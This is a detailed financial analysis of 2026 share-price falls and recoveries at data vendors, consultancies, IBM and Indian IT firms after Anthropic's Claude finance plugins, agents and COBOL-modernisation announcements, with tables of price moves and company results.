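Anthropic also published test results for Opus 4.6. The model scored 60.7%, the best result at the time, on Finance Agent, a Vals AI test of how well models research public companies' SEC filings. On Anthropic's own set of about 50 investment and finance tasks, it scored more than 23 percentage points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from a few months earlier. Anthropic advised users to keep reviewing the output, which was still necessary at that level of accuracy. But an analyst who checks Claude's drafts may cover more companies than one who writes every draft, so a bank might need fewer analysts with FactSet accounts.

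FactSet fell as much as 10% during the session. *Anthropic's New Model Can Run Financial Analyses. Financial Data Stocks Tumble* (Wolf, 2026) gave figures from the early afternoon. The figures in Wealth Professional's *Anthropic Is a market mover and its latest upgrade supercharges financial analysis* are smaller, which would fit a partial recovery before the close. The group fell again the following Tuesday, according to *S&P Global shares fall on weak 2026 forecast, AI concerns* (Biswas and Kalita, 2026).

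| Company | 5 February, early afternoon (Wolf) | 5 February (Wealth Professional) | 10 February, close (Biswas and Kalita) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactSet | −9.1% | −6.7% | +0.8% |
| S&P Global | −4.2% | −3.1% | −9.7% |
| Nasdaq | −3.7% | −3.5% | −4.4% |
| Moody's | −3.3% | −0.7% | −6.8% |

Investors appear to have distinguished more between companies on 5 February than on 3 February. FactSet, which sells a working environment for analysts, lost at least twice as much as the two rating agencies. Some analysts still thought the reaction was excessive. In *Anthropic's Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff*, Nolan (2026) quoted the research firm Gartner, which considered Cowork and its plugins a threat to individual office tasks but not a replacement for software that runs a company's critical operations. This is more reassuring for a maker of payroll systems than for FactSet, because much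 of what analysts do with FactSet is individual office tasks.

A weak profit forecast from S&P Global triggered the fall of 10 February. The company forecast adjusted profit of $19.40 to $19.65 a share for 2026, with the midpoint about 2% below analysts' average estimate of $19.94. It expected revenue to grow by 6.6% to 8.6%, down from 9% in 2025, according to The Daily Upside. Nervousness about AI probably made the fall larger, since a company's shares rarely drop by a tenth over a 2% shortfall in one year's profit. JPMorgan's analysts thought market prices reflected "the most bearish possible outcome" and had fallen too far.

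The details of S&P Global's results did not fit the fear of AI very well. Analysts at RBC Capital Markets blamed weaker growth in the fees it charges to rate new debt, and disappointing revenue and margins in market intelligence, the division that sells data and tools to analysts. That division is the most exposed to Claude, but it was the only one whose growth picked up in the quarter.

### The finance plugins of 24 February

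Anthropic released plugins for investment professionals on 24 February. *Install financial services plugins for Cowork* describes a core plugin for financial analysis and four others that build on it. With the core plugin, Claude builds the standard valuation models, which compare a company with similar ones, value it by the cash it should generate, or test a leveraged buyout (a purchase made largely with borrowed money).

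The investment-banking plugin drafts the documents for selling a company and lists possible buyers. The equity-research plugin helps with earnings updates, first reports on a share and the search for new investment ideas. In private equity, Claude screens deals, works through due-diligence checklists and drafts memos for the investment committee. The wealth-management plugin helps an adviser prepare for client meetings, write financial plans, rebalance portfolios and find losing investments to sell for a tax benefit.

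FactSet and MSCI supplied connectors, while S&P Global and LSEG contributed their own plugins, according to The Decoder. The core plugin's list of connectors now also includes Morningstar, its private-company database PitchBook, Moody's and several smaller suppliers. FactSet shares rose 7% that afternoon, and S&P Global and MSCI also rose, according to StockStory's *Why FactSet (FDS) Stock Is Up Today* (2026).

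Emily Prince, who runs analytics and AI at LSEG, explained how Claude uses LSEG's data in *Supercharge Claude's financial skills with LSEG data* (2026). When an analyst has to brief a trading desk before the market opens, Claude follows the plugin's instructions for a morning note. It fetches overnight headlines on the analyst's companies from LSEG's news service, adds the previous day's closing prices and recent returns, and charts the latest movements. Prince estimated that this saves most of an hour. For a valuation, Claude fetches government bond yields and the share's past sensitivity to the market, and uses them to set the discount rate.

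The plugin selects the LSEG service that holds each figure, so the analyst does not have to know which one to use. The plugin is free, but the firm needs an existing subscription to the relevant LSEG data and credentials that link Claude to it. Anthropic also warns that its connectors may require a separate subscription from the data company.

The fears over AI also extended to insurance and wealth management. Verisk, which sells data to insurers for underwriting and claims, lost nearly 5% on 10 February. Biswas and Kalita reported its fall alongside those of S&P Global's other peers after S&P Global's weak forecast. Wealth managers had a more direct reason to worry on 24 February, when Anthropic released a plugin that does much of the preparation for client meetings. Advisers must still win clients' trust and take responsibility for the advice, which is a large part of what clients pay for.

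### Fewer seats or more data licences

On the pessimistic view, per-seat pricing is a problem here too, because a bank needs fewer FactSet accounts if Claude does more of its analysts' work. FactSet's subscriptions average about $10,000 a year per user, although that figure includes data feeds that it does not sell by the user. At that price, a client that went from 100 users to 70 would save $300,000 a year. To make up the lost revenue, FactSet would have to charge that client another $300,000 a year for data used by the client's AI agents.

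The data companies expect to charge for AI's use of their data. They argue that AI makes this data more valuable, because an agent following the markets needs accurate figures just as an analyst does. David Schwimmer, LSEG's chief executive, said in October 2025, "AI cannot replicate or replace our real-time data." An agent may also request far more data than a person would, since it can check 500 companies overnight. In Anthropic's *Agents for financial services*, published in May, FactSet reported that banks, asset managers and hedge funds increasingly wanted to run AI directly on selected sets of its data.

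Both readings can be true of the same company, and the outcome then depends on the price it can charge. A supplier of something unique, such as a credit rating or an exchange's live prices, can charge for an agent's use much as it charges for a person's. A supplier of standardised company accounts has less power over price. In its instructions, Anthropic invites users to swap one data connector for another, and its partners in May included Financial Modeling Prep and Fiscal AI, which supply figures from company accounts. An analyst who has spent ten years learning FactSet's screens has a good reason to stay with FactSet, but an agent has no such reason to prefer one supplier's figures. Easier switching seems a greater danger to FactSet than the loss of seats alone, because it could also lower the price of the data.

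In February, Hugh Logue of Outsell, a research firm that covers information companies, thought Claude was worse than the vendors' products but was more worried about Claude's price and how fast it was improving. Anthropic's best score on Finance Agent, the test of research in SEC filings, rose from 60.7% in February to 64.37% in May with Claude Opus 4.7. That progress is steady, but it doesn't show that checked data has lost most of its value.

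Investors still had doubts about FactSet even though it was already an Anthropic partner. On 5 May, Anthropic announced ten finance agents, including one that builds and maintains financial models and another that reads company results and updates them. FactSet's shares fell as much as 8.1%, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Unveils AI Agents to Field Financial Services Tasks* (2026), and Morningstar's fell more than 3%.

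To keep its product visible to users, Moody's supplied an app that puts its tools inside Claude, along with its credit ratings and data on more than 600 million companies. Users stay in Claude but still see that they are using Moody's tools, which should make it easier for Moody's to charge for more than raw figures.

There is less evidence of a move from per-seat to usage pricing. LSEG's published conditions cover access and rely on clients' existing subscriptions. FactSet still reports annual subscription value, the revenue it expects from current subscriptions over the next twelve months, and breaks it down only by region, so its results do not show how much clients pay for data that agents use. FN2's *Earnings Intelligence*, an automated summary, attributes part of the pressure on FactSet's margin to token costs, the usage fees for running AI models. If FactSet pays for AI by use and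 sells it within a fixed subscription, its heaviest users become its least profitable, which would give it a reason to change its prices even if clients kept all their seats.

### FactSet's results since the selloff

FactSet's results are a good test of the pessimistic reading because the company depends so much on analysts. In September 2025, it forecast organic growth in subscription value of 4% to 6% for the year to August 2026 (FactSet, 2025). Growth in the last quarter before the selloff, reported in December, was near the top of that range (FactSet, 2025). Growth then sped up. FactSet raised its forecast in March to between 5.4% and 6.7% (FactSet, 2026), reported another increase in growth in July (FactSet, 2026), and finished the year at 7.0% (FactSet, 2026).

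| Quarter ending | Organic growth in subscription value | Users | Adjusted operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2025 | 5.9% | 239,863 | 36.2% |
| 28 February 2026 | 6.7% | 241,352 | 35.0% |
| 31 May 2026 | 7.1% | Over 247,000 | 34.0% |
| 31 August 2026 | 7.0% | – | – |

The number of FactSet users rose by about 3% between November and May, though it should have fallen if banks were giving up seats. Subscription value per user stayed at around $10,000. Clients kept more than 95% of their subscriptions by value, and the contracts they renewed in the spring were on average 30% longer than before. A client that expected Claude to replace FactSet within a year or two would be unlikely to sign for longer, unless FactSet offered a generous discount. Longer contracts also mean that some clients who change their minds will take longer to leave.

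In the quarter to May, FactSet's revenue rose 6.4% but its adjusted net income was flat, mainly because it spent more on pay and technology. Adjusted earnings per share rose 6.1% only because buybacks had reduced the number of shares by about 6%. The margin was already slipping before February, so the selloff cannot be the cause. But FactSet may have to keep spending on AI to keep its clients, and that can hurt shareholders even while revenue grows.

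The full-year figures show the same split. Adjusted earnings reached $18.01 a share, above the company's forecast, while reported profit fell because of restructuring costs (Holloway, 2026, *FactSet Q4 earnings beat masks GAAP profit slide*). On 10 November, FactSet repeated its forecast of 5.0% to 6.5% organic growth for the year to August 2027 (dpa-AFX, 2026, *FactSet Reaffirms FY27 Outlook*). That would be a slowdown, although FactSet also started the previous year with a cautious forecast and beat it.

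Investors remain sceptical about FactSet's growth. StockStory's *FactSet (NYSE:FDS) Posts Better-Than-Expected Sales In Q3 CY2026* (2026) put the company's market value at $9.25 billion at the end of September, or roughly $256 a share. That is about a sixth more than the average of $219 that FactSet paid for its own shares between March and May, but only about 13 times the adjusted profit it forecast for the coming year. If profit is a fair stand-in for cash and investors require a return of 8%, the formula for valuing a steadily growing company implies long-run growth of less than half a percent a year. With a required return of 10%, it implies about 2.4%. Both rates are far below the 7% at which FactSet's subscriptions have just grown.

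## Consultancies, IBM and outsourcing companies in the United States and Europe

Consultancies and outsourcing companies mostly sell their employees' work, and they own much less of the information customers need than FactSet and the legal publishers do. An AI agent that can do the same work therefore competes with them more directly. Their shares fell too on Tuesday 3 February, but investors also had some ordinary bad news to react to that day.

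### Gartner's results

Gartner, an American firm that sells research and advice about technology, lost 20.9% and closed at its lowest price in five years, according to Pedone in *Why Gartner and other IT stocks got slammed on Tuesday*. That was a bigger fall than LegalZoom's. But Gartner had published its annual results that morning, and had forecast adjusted earnings for 2026 of at least $12.30 a share, well below analysts' average estimate of $13.52, and revenue of at least $6.455 billion, against an estimate of $6.703 billion.

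The revenue gap looks worse than it was. According to S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Gartner, Inc. FQ4 2025 Earnings Call Transcripts* (2026), Gartner had agreed the week before to sell a business called Digital Markets, and left it out of the forecast. The forecast covers only Gartner's three main segments. Everything else brought in $50 million in the last quarter of 2025, or about $200 million a year at that rate. If analysts' estimates still included that revenue, it accounts for most of the $248 million shortfall. The earnings forecast is also cautious, because it assumes that Gartner will buy back only enough shares to offset new ones, whereas its buybacks cut the share count by 8% in 2025.

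Pedone took Gartner's comments as a sign of sustained trouble from AI. On the call, Gene Hall, the chief executive, listed several causes: US federal spending cuts, changing tariffs, changes in funding for states and schools, a difficult year for technology companies outside AI, and problems in particular countries. He said executives had responded to several years of volatility by "slowing and deferring everything possible". The value of Gartner's contracts grew 1% in 2025, or 4% excluding federal clients.

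AI may still have hurt Gartner somewhat. Gartner expected about 80% of its 2026 revenue to come from subscription research, and clients can now ask a chatbot simple questions about software. New sales to technology buyers fell about 5% in the quarter, even excluding federal clients. But clients asked Gartner about AI more than about any other subject, so AI also gave them a reason to keep subscribing.

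Other companies' shares fell with Gartner's. Barchart reported that Accenture, the largest listed IT consultancy, fell 8.7%, and blamed the news that Gartner's consulting revenue had fallen 12.8%. That decline is weak evidence of lower demand for consulting. Gartner (2026) reported consulting revenue of $133.6 million for the quarter, down from $153.2 million a year earlier and less than 8% of the company's total. The segment's revenue fell by only about 1% over the whole of 2025, and Gartner expected it to grow 3% in 2026. The quarterly decline of about $20 million is also very small compared with Accenture's consulting revenue of more than $9 billion a quarter.

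The IT-services company Cognizant also fell that day. David Koning, an analyst at Baird, thought Anthropic's launch could be behind the weakness in IT-services shares, but added that Gartner's results might be "causing a little consternation as well". Investors had both pieces of news at the time, so Accenture's 8.7% fall can't be attributed to fear of AI alone.

### Outsourced office work

Shares in Genpact and ExlService also fell on 3 February. Both companies do business-process outsourcing, running clients' routine office work such as claims, payroll or customer service. Their shareholders had a better reason than FactSet's to worry about Anthropic's 30 January plugins, because the finance plugin helps with routine bookkeeping, which takes up much of an outsourced finance department's time.

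The plugin covers much less than an outsourcing contract, though. In February it helped one employee on one computer. A contract may cover thousands of invoices a day, as well as cases that fit no rule, records for auditors and responsibility for mistakes. A client that brings the work in-house has to handle all of this itself. Lower prices are probably the more immediate risk for outsourcing companies. Once a company can do the same work with fewer people, its clients will ask for part of the saving when they renew their contracts.

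Outsourcing companies can respond by building AI into their services. Accenture, which sells outsourced operations as well as advice, describes such a contract with Bath & Body Works, an American retailer, in its *Third Quarter Fiscal 2026 Financial Results Conference Call Transcript* (2026). Accenture brings together operations that had been scattered across the business, automates some of the manual work, and keeps people in charge. Julie Sweet, Accenture's chief executive, said clients now want more consulting and AI expertise in these contracts.

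Accenture's revenue from outsourced operations grew by a high single-digit percentage in the quarter to May, while its total revenue grew 3%. So by the spring its clients had not begun taking back routine work on a large scale. Genpact and ExlService are much smaller and have fewer other services to sell, so they may find it harder to make up for lower prices.

### IBM and the COBOL post

COBOL is a programming language from 1959. Banks, insurers, airlines and governments still use it for payments and records, often on mainframes, the large central computers that IBM makes. In its post of 23 February, Anthropic cited an estimate that COBOL handles 95% of cash-machine transactions in the United States. Most of the programmers who built these systems have retired, and only a handful of universities teach the language. The documentation is out of date after decades of changes to the systems.

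The costly step in replacing such a system is finding out what it does. Suppose one program at a bank calculates interest and writes the balances to a file. Another program, written ten years later, reads that file and prints tax statements. Neither program calls the other, so an engineer who traces only the calls between programs will miss the connection. If the bank rewrites the first program and changes the order of the file's columns, the tax statements will come out wrong, perhaps months later. A large system can have thousands of links like this, and the people who knew about them have left.

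According to Anthropic, Claude Code can do most of this analysis. It reads all the code, finds where each program starts, follows the data between programs, and looks for links through shared files and databases. It then describes each process and marks which parts are risky to change and which could safely move first. Later it can translate COBOL into a modern language such as Java, one component at a time, and build the connections that let old and new code run side by side.

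Anthropic left engineers to choose what to modernise first, design the new system, and judge what regulators require and how much risk the business can take. They also decide whether the tests Claude proposes are enough to show that the new code gives the same results as the old. At a bank, one error they miss can affect millions of accounts. In its post, Anthropic also promised that teams could finish in quarters instead of years, but it named no customer that had done so.

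Reuters reported that IBM's shares fell 13.2% that day, and Indian IT shares fell the next morning. Vlastelica (2026), in *IBM Sinks Most Since 2000 as Anthropic Touts COBOL Modernization*, put IBM's loss for February at 27%, possibly its worst month since 1968. Those two figures imply that the shares had already lost about 16% that month before Anthropic published the post, so more than half of the February decline needs another explanation.

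IBM sells mainframes, the software that runs on them, and consulting for clients who want to change their systems. The consulting business is the most exposed, because Claude would read the code that clients now pay consultants to read. But IBM may lose less of this business than it seems. Anthropic argues that modernisation had stalled because few clients would pay for it, and IBM earns no fees from projects that never start. If the price drops far enough, more banks may go ahead, and many will still want help with planning and testing.

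The threat to the mainframes depends on which kind of modernisation a client chooses. Anthropic lists four:

- Rehosting moves the COBOL unchanged to cheaper machines. This takes business from IBM, but clients could already do it without AI.
- Refactoring tidies the code without changing what it does, and the client can stay on the mainframe.
- Rewriting converts the code into a language such as Java. Anthropic expects AI to change the cost of this option most, but a mainframe can run Java too.
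- Replacing means buying a finished commercial product instead, if one fits.

Banks keep mainframes largely because these machines process huge numbers of transactions with almost no interruptions, and a new programming language does not change that. IBM has also sold its own AI tool for explaining COBOL and translating it into Java since 2023. A 13% fall in IBM's value seems a large reaction to a short blog post about work that IBM also does.

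A better argument for selling is that customers have stayed with IBM partly because leaving was difficult. Once a bank understands its own code, it can ask other suppliers for quotes, and IBM may have to charge less to keep it, though this would take years to show up in IBM's results.

Later in the spring, about three months after Gartner's results, Barchart reported that two financial firms, Wedbush and BMO Capital, had revised their views of IBM because its consulting business was weak. Accenture's shares fell 6.7% in response. The comments Barchart quoted do not mention AI, and the weakness could have come from clients putting off projects because of tariffs rather than from clients using Claude.

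### The Citrini scenario

That Monday, investors also had a new report from Citrini Research to read, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, by James van Geelen and Alap Shah. People viewed it millions of times online. Van Geelen and Shah called it a thought exercise and said it was a scenario, not a prediction.

In the scenario, AI agents take over any service whose selling point is "I will navigate complexity that you find tedious". They take over travel booking early, followed by financial advice, tax preparation and routine legal work. Well-paid professionals lose their jobs and move into gig work, which pushes down wages across the economy. Unemployment reaches 10.2%, and the S&P 500 falls 38% from its peak. The losses then spread to mortgages and to lenders that have financed software companies. Measured national output keeps growing, but little of the money reaches people who would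 spend it. Van Geelen and Shah called this "Ghost GDP".

Their description of vulnerable work fits these companies well. Insurers outsource claims processing, and banks hire people to read their COBOL code, largely because the work is complicated and tedious.

Critics, including *The Economist*, replied that the note got its economics wrong. National output and national spending are two measures of the same thing, so if consumers buy less, output can keep growing only if somebody else buys more, such as the owners of AI companies, businesses that invest, the government or foreign customers. Mass layoffs could cause a recession, since shareholders tend to spend less of each extra dollar than people who live on wages. But output also falls in a recession, and governments and central banks usually respond by spending more or cutting interest rates. Output probably could not keep growing for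 long while demand collapsed.

This reply does not settle much for IBM's shareholders, because a forecast can be wrong about the whole economy and still be right about particular companies. It is also unclear how far Citrini's scenario moved IBM's shares, since a story about mass unemployment does not explain why IBM in particular had its worst day in 25 years. The COBOL post was probably the main cause, though the scenario may have made investors more willing to believe the worst.

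### Accenture's fall in June and its recovery

On 18 June, four months after IBM's smaller fall, Accenture's shares fell 18% to $127.98, according to HFS Research's *Accenture slide puts AI consulting trade in focus* (2026). The S&P 500 rose 1.1% that day, so the cause lay with Accenture or its industry. The Next Web's *Accenture had its worst stock day ever* reported that this fall was the company's largest in one day on record. Capgemini, a French rival, lost 8.9%, and Infosys, Cognizant and IBM lost between 5.7% and 10.5%.

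A small cut to Accenture's revenue forecast set off a fall that cost shareholders about $17 billion. In March, Accenture (2026) expected revenue to grow by 3% to 5% in the year to August, excluding exchange-rate movements. In June, Accenture (2026) lowered only the top of the range, to 4%, which reduced the midpoint by half a percentage point, or about $350 million of revenue.

Jain and Khandelwal (2026), in *Accenture postQ*, also pointed to weak bookings (the value of new contracts signed in the quarter), mainly in managed services, where Accenture runs a client's systems or operations for it. Bryan Keane, an analyst at Citi, told Accenture's managers that managed-services bookings were a little over $2 billion below Citi's estimate. Accenture also forecast revenue of $17.75 billion to $18.4 billion for the next quarter, and even the top of that range was below analysts' average estimate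 of $18.47 billion.

Sweet gave several reasons, none of them AI. The conflict in the Middle East had cost about $100 million of revenue, half of it in the region and half from clients elsewhere who held back on optional projects. It had also cost about $400 million of new bookings in the region. A couple of large managed-services contracts had slipped into the next financial year, for reasons Sweet described as specific to those clients. Cuts in US federal work were also reducing growth by about one percentage point, though this was already known by June.

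Bloomberg Intelligence saw it differently, writing that "AI is disrupting demand across consulting and managed service". Surinder Thind of Jefferies had already explained how that might happen, in the Financial Times' *Will the IT consulting share price rout ever end?* He argued that each new model shortens the time a large IT project takes, so a client who waits may get the same project for less. If Thind is right, AI could be behind some of the delays that Accenture blamed on the war or on individual clients. It is hard to tell from the outside whether a client is waiting for cheaper work or is worried about fuel prices.

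Sweet argued that AI brings Accenture more work than it takes away. Companies have to put their data and systems in order before they can use AI widely, and at least half of Accenture's advanced AI projects lead to a data project. Anthropic's Mythos model, launched in April, prompted more than 1,000 enquiries from clients worried about their cyber defences, although the shares fell 10%. But Sweet admitted that clients' budgets had not been growing, "even with AI". A client that spends more of a fixed budget on AI has to cut something else, which may be a project Accenture would have won.

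At $127.98, Accenture traded at about nine times the profit it forecast for the year. Under the standard formula for valuing a steadily growing company, that price implies that profit will shrink by almost 3% a year forever, assuming that profit stands in for cash and investors require a return of 8%. Thind had said that investors were beginning to expect falling revenue for the whole industry, and Accenture's price after 18 June is consistent with that, although its revenue was still growing at 3%.

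Accenture's next results, on 1 October, were much better than it had forecast. The revenue figure below comes from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Accenture Q4 FY2026* (2026), the growth rates from AlphaSense's *Accenture PLC Earnings*, and the October share price from Insider Monkey's *Accenture (ACN) Soars 15.8% as Q4 Earnings, AI Bookings Crush Disruption Fears*.

| Measure | 18 June | 1 October |
|---|---|---|
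| Revenue, quarter to August | Forecast of $17.75–18.4 billion | $18.68 billion |
| Growth in the quarter, without exchange-rate effects | Forecast of 1–5% | 7% |
| Growth in the year to August, without exchange-rate effects | Forecast of 3–4% | About 5% |
| Share price at the close | $127.98 | $212.30 |

Accenture's share price on 1 October was more than a third above its level before the June fall, but still about a fifth lower than at the start of the year. The company reported growth in every region and industry group. Managed-services bookings, the main worry in June, reached $12.8 billion, or 1.4 times the revenue from that work, according to 李 in *AI“砸饭碗”担忧暂缓！*. IBM, Cognizant, Infosys and Wipro shares also rose on 1 October.

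These results favour Accenture's explanation of what went wrong in June, that clients had postponed work because of a war. Those clients could come back within a quarter. If they had instead been waiting for AI to make the work cheaper, they would have had good reason to keep waiting, because the models kept improving over the summer.

The recovery is weaker evidence about the long run. Accenture expected acquisitions to supply about 1.5 percentage points of the year's growth, so the business it already owned grew by about 3.5%. Bookings also do not show how much work Accenture must do for each dollar. More than 65% of bookings are fixed-price contracts, under which Accenture keeps the savings when AI speeds up the work, at least until the client negotiates the next contract. Revenue per employee rose during the year, and Accenture plans to hire more slowly, according to *Accenture CEO* (Fairfield,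 2026).

Accenture is also buying businesses that do not depend on its headcount. On the morning of the June fall, it announced it would pay about $4.2 billion for three companies that protect the control systems of power grids and factories. That is roughly 20 times their combined annual recurring revenue of about $208 million, a high price even for companies growing by nearly half each year. Sweet said that changing how clients pay for services they have long bought would take a while, and that starting with new kinds of work was easier.

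Accenture forecasts growth of 3% to 6% for the year to August 2027. Analysts' earlier forecasts averaged 3.9%. At $212.30, the shares cost between 14 and 15 times forecast profit, which implies long-run growth of about 1%, assuming the same 8% return. Some investors evidently still had doubts, as The Irish Times' *Will Dublin-headquartered Accenture survive or thrive in the age of AI?* (2026) described the company's investor day in mid-October as an attempt to calm jitters.

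### The AI companies' own services businesses

In May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced a company that would do some of the consultancies' work by fitting AI into clients' existing systems. Anthropic's partners were Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs. The Financial Times reported that the venture would deploy AI in businesses its private-equity backers own, which would give it customers from the start. OpenAI kept majority ownership of its venture, the OpenAI Deployment Company, according to *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026). That venture has $4 billion, with backing from TPG and Bain Capital, and began by buying Tomoro, a consulting firm. On the day OpenAI announced the venture, Accenture's market value fell below $100 billion for the first time in six years.

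Clients still need someone to install a plugin and change the way people work, and the new ventures sell that help as well. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused the consultancies of "letting the fox into the hen house" by working closely with the companies that may replace them. Accenture, for example, expected its bookings with newer AI and data partners, including Anthropic and OpenAI, to more than double in the year to August.

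For now, the ventures are much smaller than the consultancies. In October, Anthropic committed $100 million to train 10,000 engineers by the end of 2027 to build AI systems with customers. Accenture has about 798,000 employees. Kevin McVeigh, an analyst at UBS, told the Financial Times that AI companies work with firms like Accenture because their clients ask for it, and that they do not see the partnerships as a temporary route to market. Ravi Kumar, chief executive of Cognizant, called consultants a "bridge" and said companies had never managed such changes alone. Kumar has an obvious interest in saying so, but Anthropic expanded its alliance with KPMG soon after announcing its own venture, which supports his point.

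Peterson's calculations suggest that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic needs profits from consulting. Assuming that investors require a 15% return, Peterson calculated that in ten years' time OpenAI would have to generate $330 billion of cash a year to justify its valuation, and Anthropic $367 billion. Accenture generated $10.9 billion in its 2025 financial year, so a services business of that size would supply only about 3% of what either company needs. Both have much more to gain from getting every large company to use their models, and consultancies with hundreds of thousands of staff can help with that.

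The same figures give the consultancies reason to worry about being undercut on price. An AI company can afford to install its model cheaply if the client then pays to use it for years, but Accenture has no model of its own on which to earn the money back. OpenAI's Deployment Company can cut its prices only so far, because OpenAI's outside investors are due a minimum return of 17.5%, according to an Axios report cited by Peterson.

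Consultancies are changing how they charge before they are forced to. Cognizant is trying out fees that depend on the mix of people and AI agents on a project, and industry executives expect more contracts that tie the fee to a result, such as the money a client saves. The head of PwC in the United States has talked about a cheap subscription that gives clients the firm's expertise through AI. Pricing like this could let a consultancy keep some of the profit when the work takes less time, if competitors don't undercut it.

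Start-ups may do that sooner than OpenAI or Anthropic. Keane said that anyone founding an IT-services company today would begin with "a handful of employees and AI" instead of 800,000 people. Such firms can grow at first without taking revenue from Accenture, because the market is still expanding. The research firm Source Global estimates American spending on technology consulting is on course to grow 6% in 2026, up from 3% in 2025.

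## Indian IT shares in February 2026

India's large IT companies do much the same work as Accenture, but depend more on labour arbitrage. Zerodha, an Indian broker, gives the example of work that costs $150 an hour in New York and a fraction of that in Bengaluru. The largest of these companies, Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), had revenue of $7.6 billion in the quarter to September 2026 (Ujjaini Dutta, Reuters, 2026), about two-fifths of Accenture's latest quarterly figure. Most of them earn over 60% of their revenue in the United States (Thapliyal, *From 52-week high to 52-week low*, 2026), so they depend far more on American clients than on the Indian economy.

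The five companies below are in both the Nifty IT, which has ten members, and the Nifty 50, the index of India's leading shares. The prices and yearly changes come from IIFL's *Nifty 50 Ends February Slightly Lower Amid a Steep IT Decline* (2026). The February falls come from Raj's *AI shock hits IT stocks*, which gives ranges for most companies.

| Company | Price on 27 February (rupees) | Change over one year | Fall in February |
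|---|---|---|---|
| Tata Consultancy Services | 2,637 | −21.7% | 15–18% |
| Infosys | 1,300 | −20.9% | About 21% |
| HCLTech | 1,382 | −9.3% | 15–18% |
| Wipro | 201 | −24.5% | 11–18% |
| Tech Mahindra | 1,358 | −6.1% | 21–28% |

Wipro's shares performed the worst of the five over the year but had one of the smaller falls in February, perhaps because shareholders had already sold in January, when the company gave a cautious outlook.

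### The month by trading day

Indian IT shares rose at the start of February, just after India and the United States announced a trade deal. On 3 February the Nifty IT touched 40,301, its highest level in a year. It then lost most of that gain but closed about 1.5% above its level at the end of January. The closing levels below come from IIFL's *Weekly Musings* (2026) and *Weekly Market Wrap* (2026), Business Standard's *Quick Wrap* (2026), Capital Market's *Quick Wrap* (2026) and Raj.

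| Date | Nifty IT at the close | Change on the day | Change since 30 January | Source for the close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January | 38,036 | −1.0% | – | IIFL |
| 4 February | 36,346 | −5.9% | −4.4% | Business Standard |
| 6 February | 35,611 | −1.5% | −6.4% | IIFL |
| 12 February | 33,160 | −5.5% | −12.8% | IIFL |
| 13 February | 32,682 | −1.4% | −14.1% | IIFL |
| 17 February | 33,075 | +1.0% | −13.0% | IIFL |
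| 23 February | 31,551 | −1.4% | −17.1% | Business Standard |
| 24 February | 30,054 | −4.7% | −21.0% | Capital Market |
| 27 February | 30,604 | +0.2% | −19.5% | Raj |

About three-quarters of the month's fall came on three days, the 4th, 12th and 24th. On 4 February Infosys lost 7.3% and TCS 7.0%, and the IT index had its worst day since March 2020, according to Rediff's *Worst Week In 4 Months* (2026). The Nifty 50 rose slightly the same day, so the fall did not extend to Indian shares as a whole.

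The fall of 12 February is harder to link to a product. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 a week earlier, and its release of Cowork for Windows on the 10th was a minor development for a company with half a million programmers. The brokerage Nirmal Bang blamed both Anthropic and Palantir, an American data-software company. Palantir had said it could move a client from an older version of SAP's business software to the current one in weeks instead of years (Mudgill 2026, *Infosys, TCS, Wipro, HCL Tech*). Indian companies earn fees from such long projects, so this claim threatened them more directly than a contract-review plugin did.

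Reports differ on when the index had last been as low as it was that day. Free Press Journal's *AI 'SaaSpocalypse' Wipes ₹1.6 Lakh Crore* (2026) called the close a four-month low, while Rediff's *What Caused Nifty IT's 6% Fall On Thu?* (2026) called it the lowest in more than nine months. The longer period is better supported because Rediff gives the date when the index was last lower, 17 April 2025.

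Indian IT shares recovered on 17 February, when some investors bought shares they thought had become cheap and Infosys announced a partnership with Anthropic. The index fell in each of the next five sessions, ending with the 4.7% drop on the 24th. That drop came the morning after Anthropic's COBOL post and IBM's fall, while the Citrini report was also circulating. LTIMindtree, Tech Mahindra and Persistent Systems each lost more than 6%.

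The 1.4% loss on Monday 23 February needs a different explanation from Tuesday's, because Indian trading had closed by the time IBM's shares fell on Monday. The likelier cause is a set of downgrades from the investment bank Jefferies.

### From New York to Mumbai

Infosys and Wipro shares also trade in New York as American depositary receipts. A bank holds the Indian shares and issues receipts against them, which investors can trade in dollars while Mumbai is closed. If a receipt falls 5% overnight, an Indian seller will struggle to get the previous day's price when Mumbai opens, because a buyer could pay less in New York.

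Both companies' receipts fell by around 5% on the night of 3 February, according to Outlook Money's *Infosys, TCS, HCL Tech Shares Fall Up To 9%*. The next morning the whole index dropped sharply at the opening and was down 7.3% at its lowest. TCS has no American listing, but it fell almost as far as Infosys because traders assumed the same news applied to it.

The clearest case is Friday 13 February. Infosys's depositary receipts had fallen 9.4% overnight and Wipro's 4.6%. The Nifty IT opened 5.0% below Thursday's close, near its low for the day, then recovered to finish 1.4% down.

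The overnight figures can exaggerate the new bad news, though. Infosys had already lost about 5.5% in Mumbai on the 12th, hours before New York opened, so more than half of that 9.4% fall was American investors catching up with the Indian market. The index had opened only 1.9% lower on the 12th and lost the rest during the Indian session, so at least part of that day's selling originated in India.

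### The value lost and the 23-year claim

The ten companies' combined value fell from 31.4 trillion rupees at the end of January to 25.53 trillion at the end of February, according to *FPIs sold IT stocks heavily despite positive net inflows in February* (Sethuraman, 2026). The loss of 5.87 trillion rupees was about $65 billion at the late-February exchange rate. Raj gives a slightly lower figure of nearly 5.7 trillion rupees.

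The larger dollar figure of $68.6 billion, from Rajeswaran (2026) of Reuters, covers February only up to the 24th, when the index closed at its lowest. By then TCS had lost $21.9 billion and Infosys $16.3 billion, together more than half the total. Coforge, a much smaller company, had the steepest percentage fall, at 26.8%. 5paisa's *Nifty IT Falls 3.5% To 52-Week Low Of 30,417.75* (2026) gives a lower figure of ₹5.05 lakh crore, which runs only to the close on the 23rd. These totals mostly agree after adjusting for the different dates.

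The claim that February was the worst month for Indian IT shares in 23 years dates from 24 February, when Reuters reported that they were on course for their worst month since April 2003. That was correct at the time, because the index was down 20.99%, slightly more than the 20.9% it fell in September 2008, during the financial crisis, according to Iyer in *IT Sector's AI Fears Overshadow Banking Strength*. The index regained 1.8% over the next three sessions and finished the month down 19.5%, less than in September 2008.

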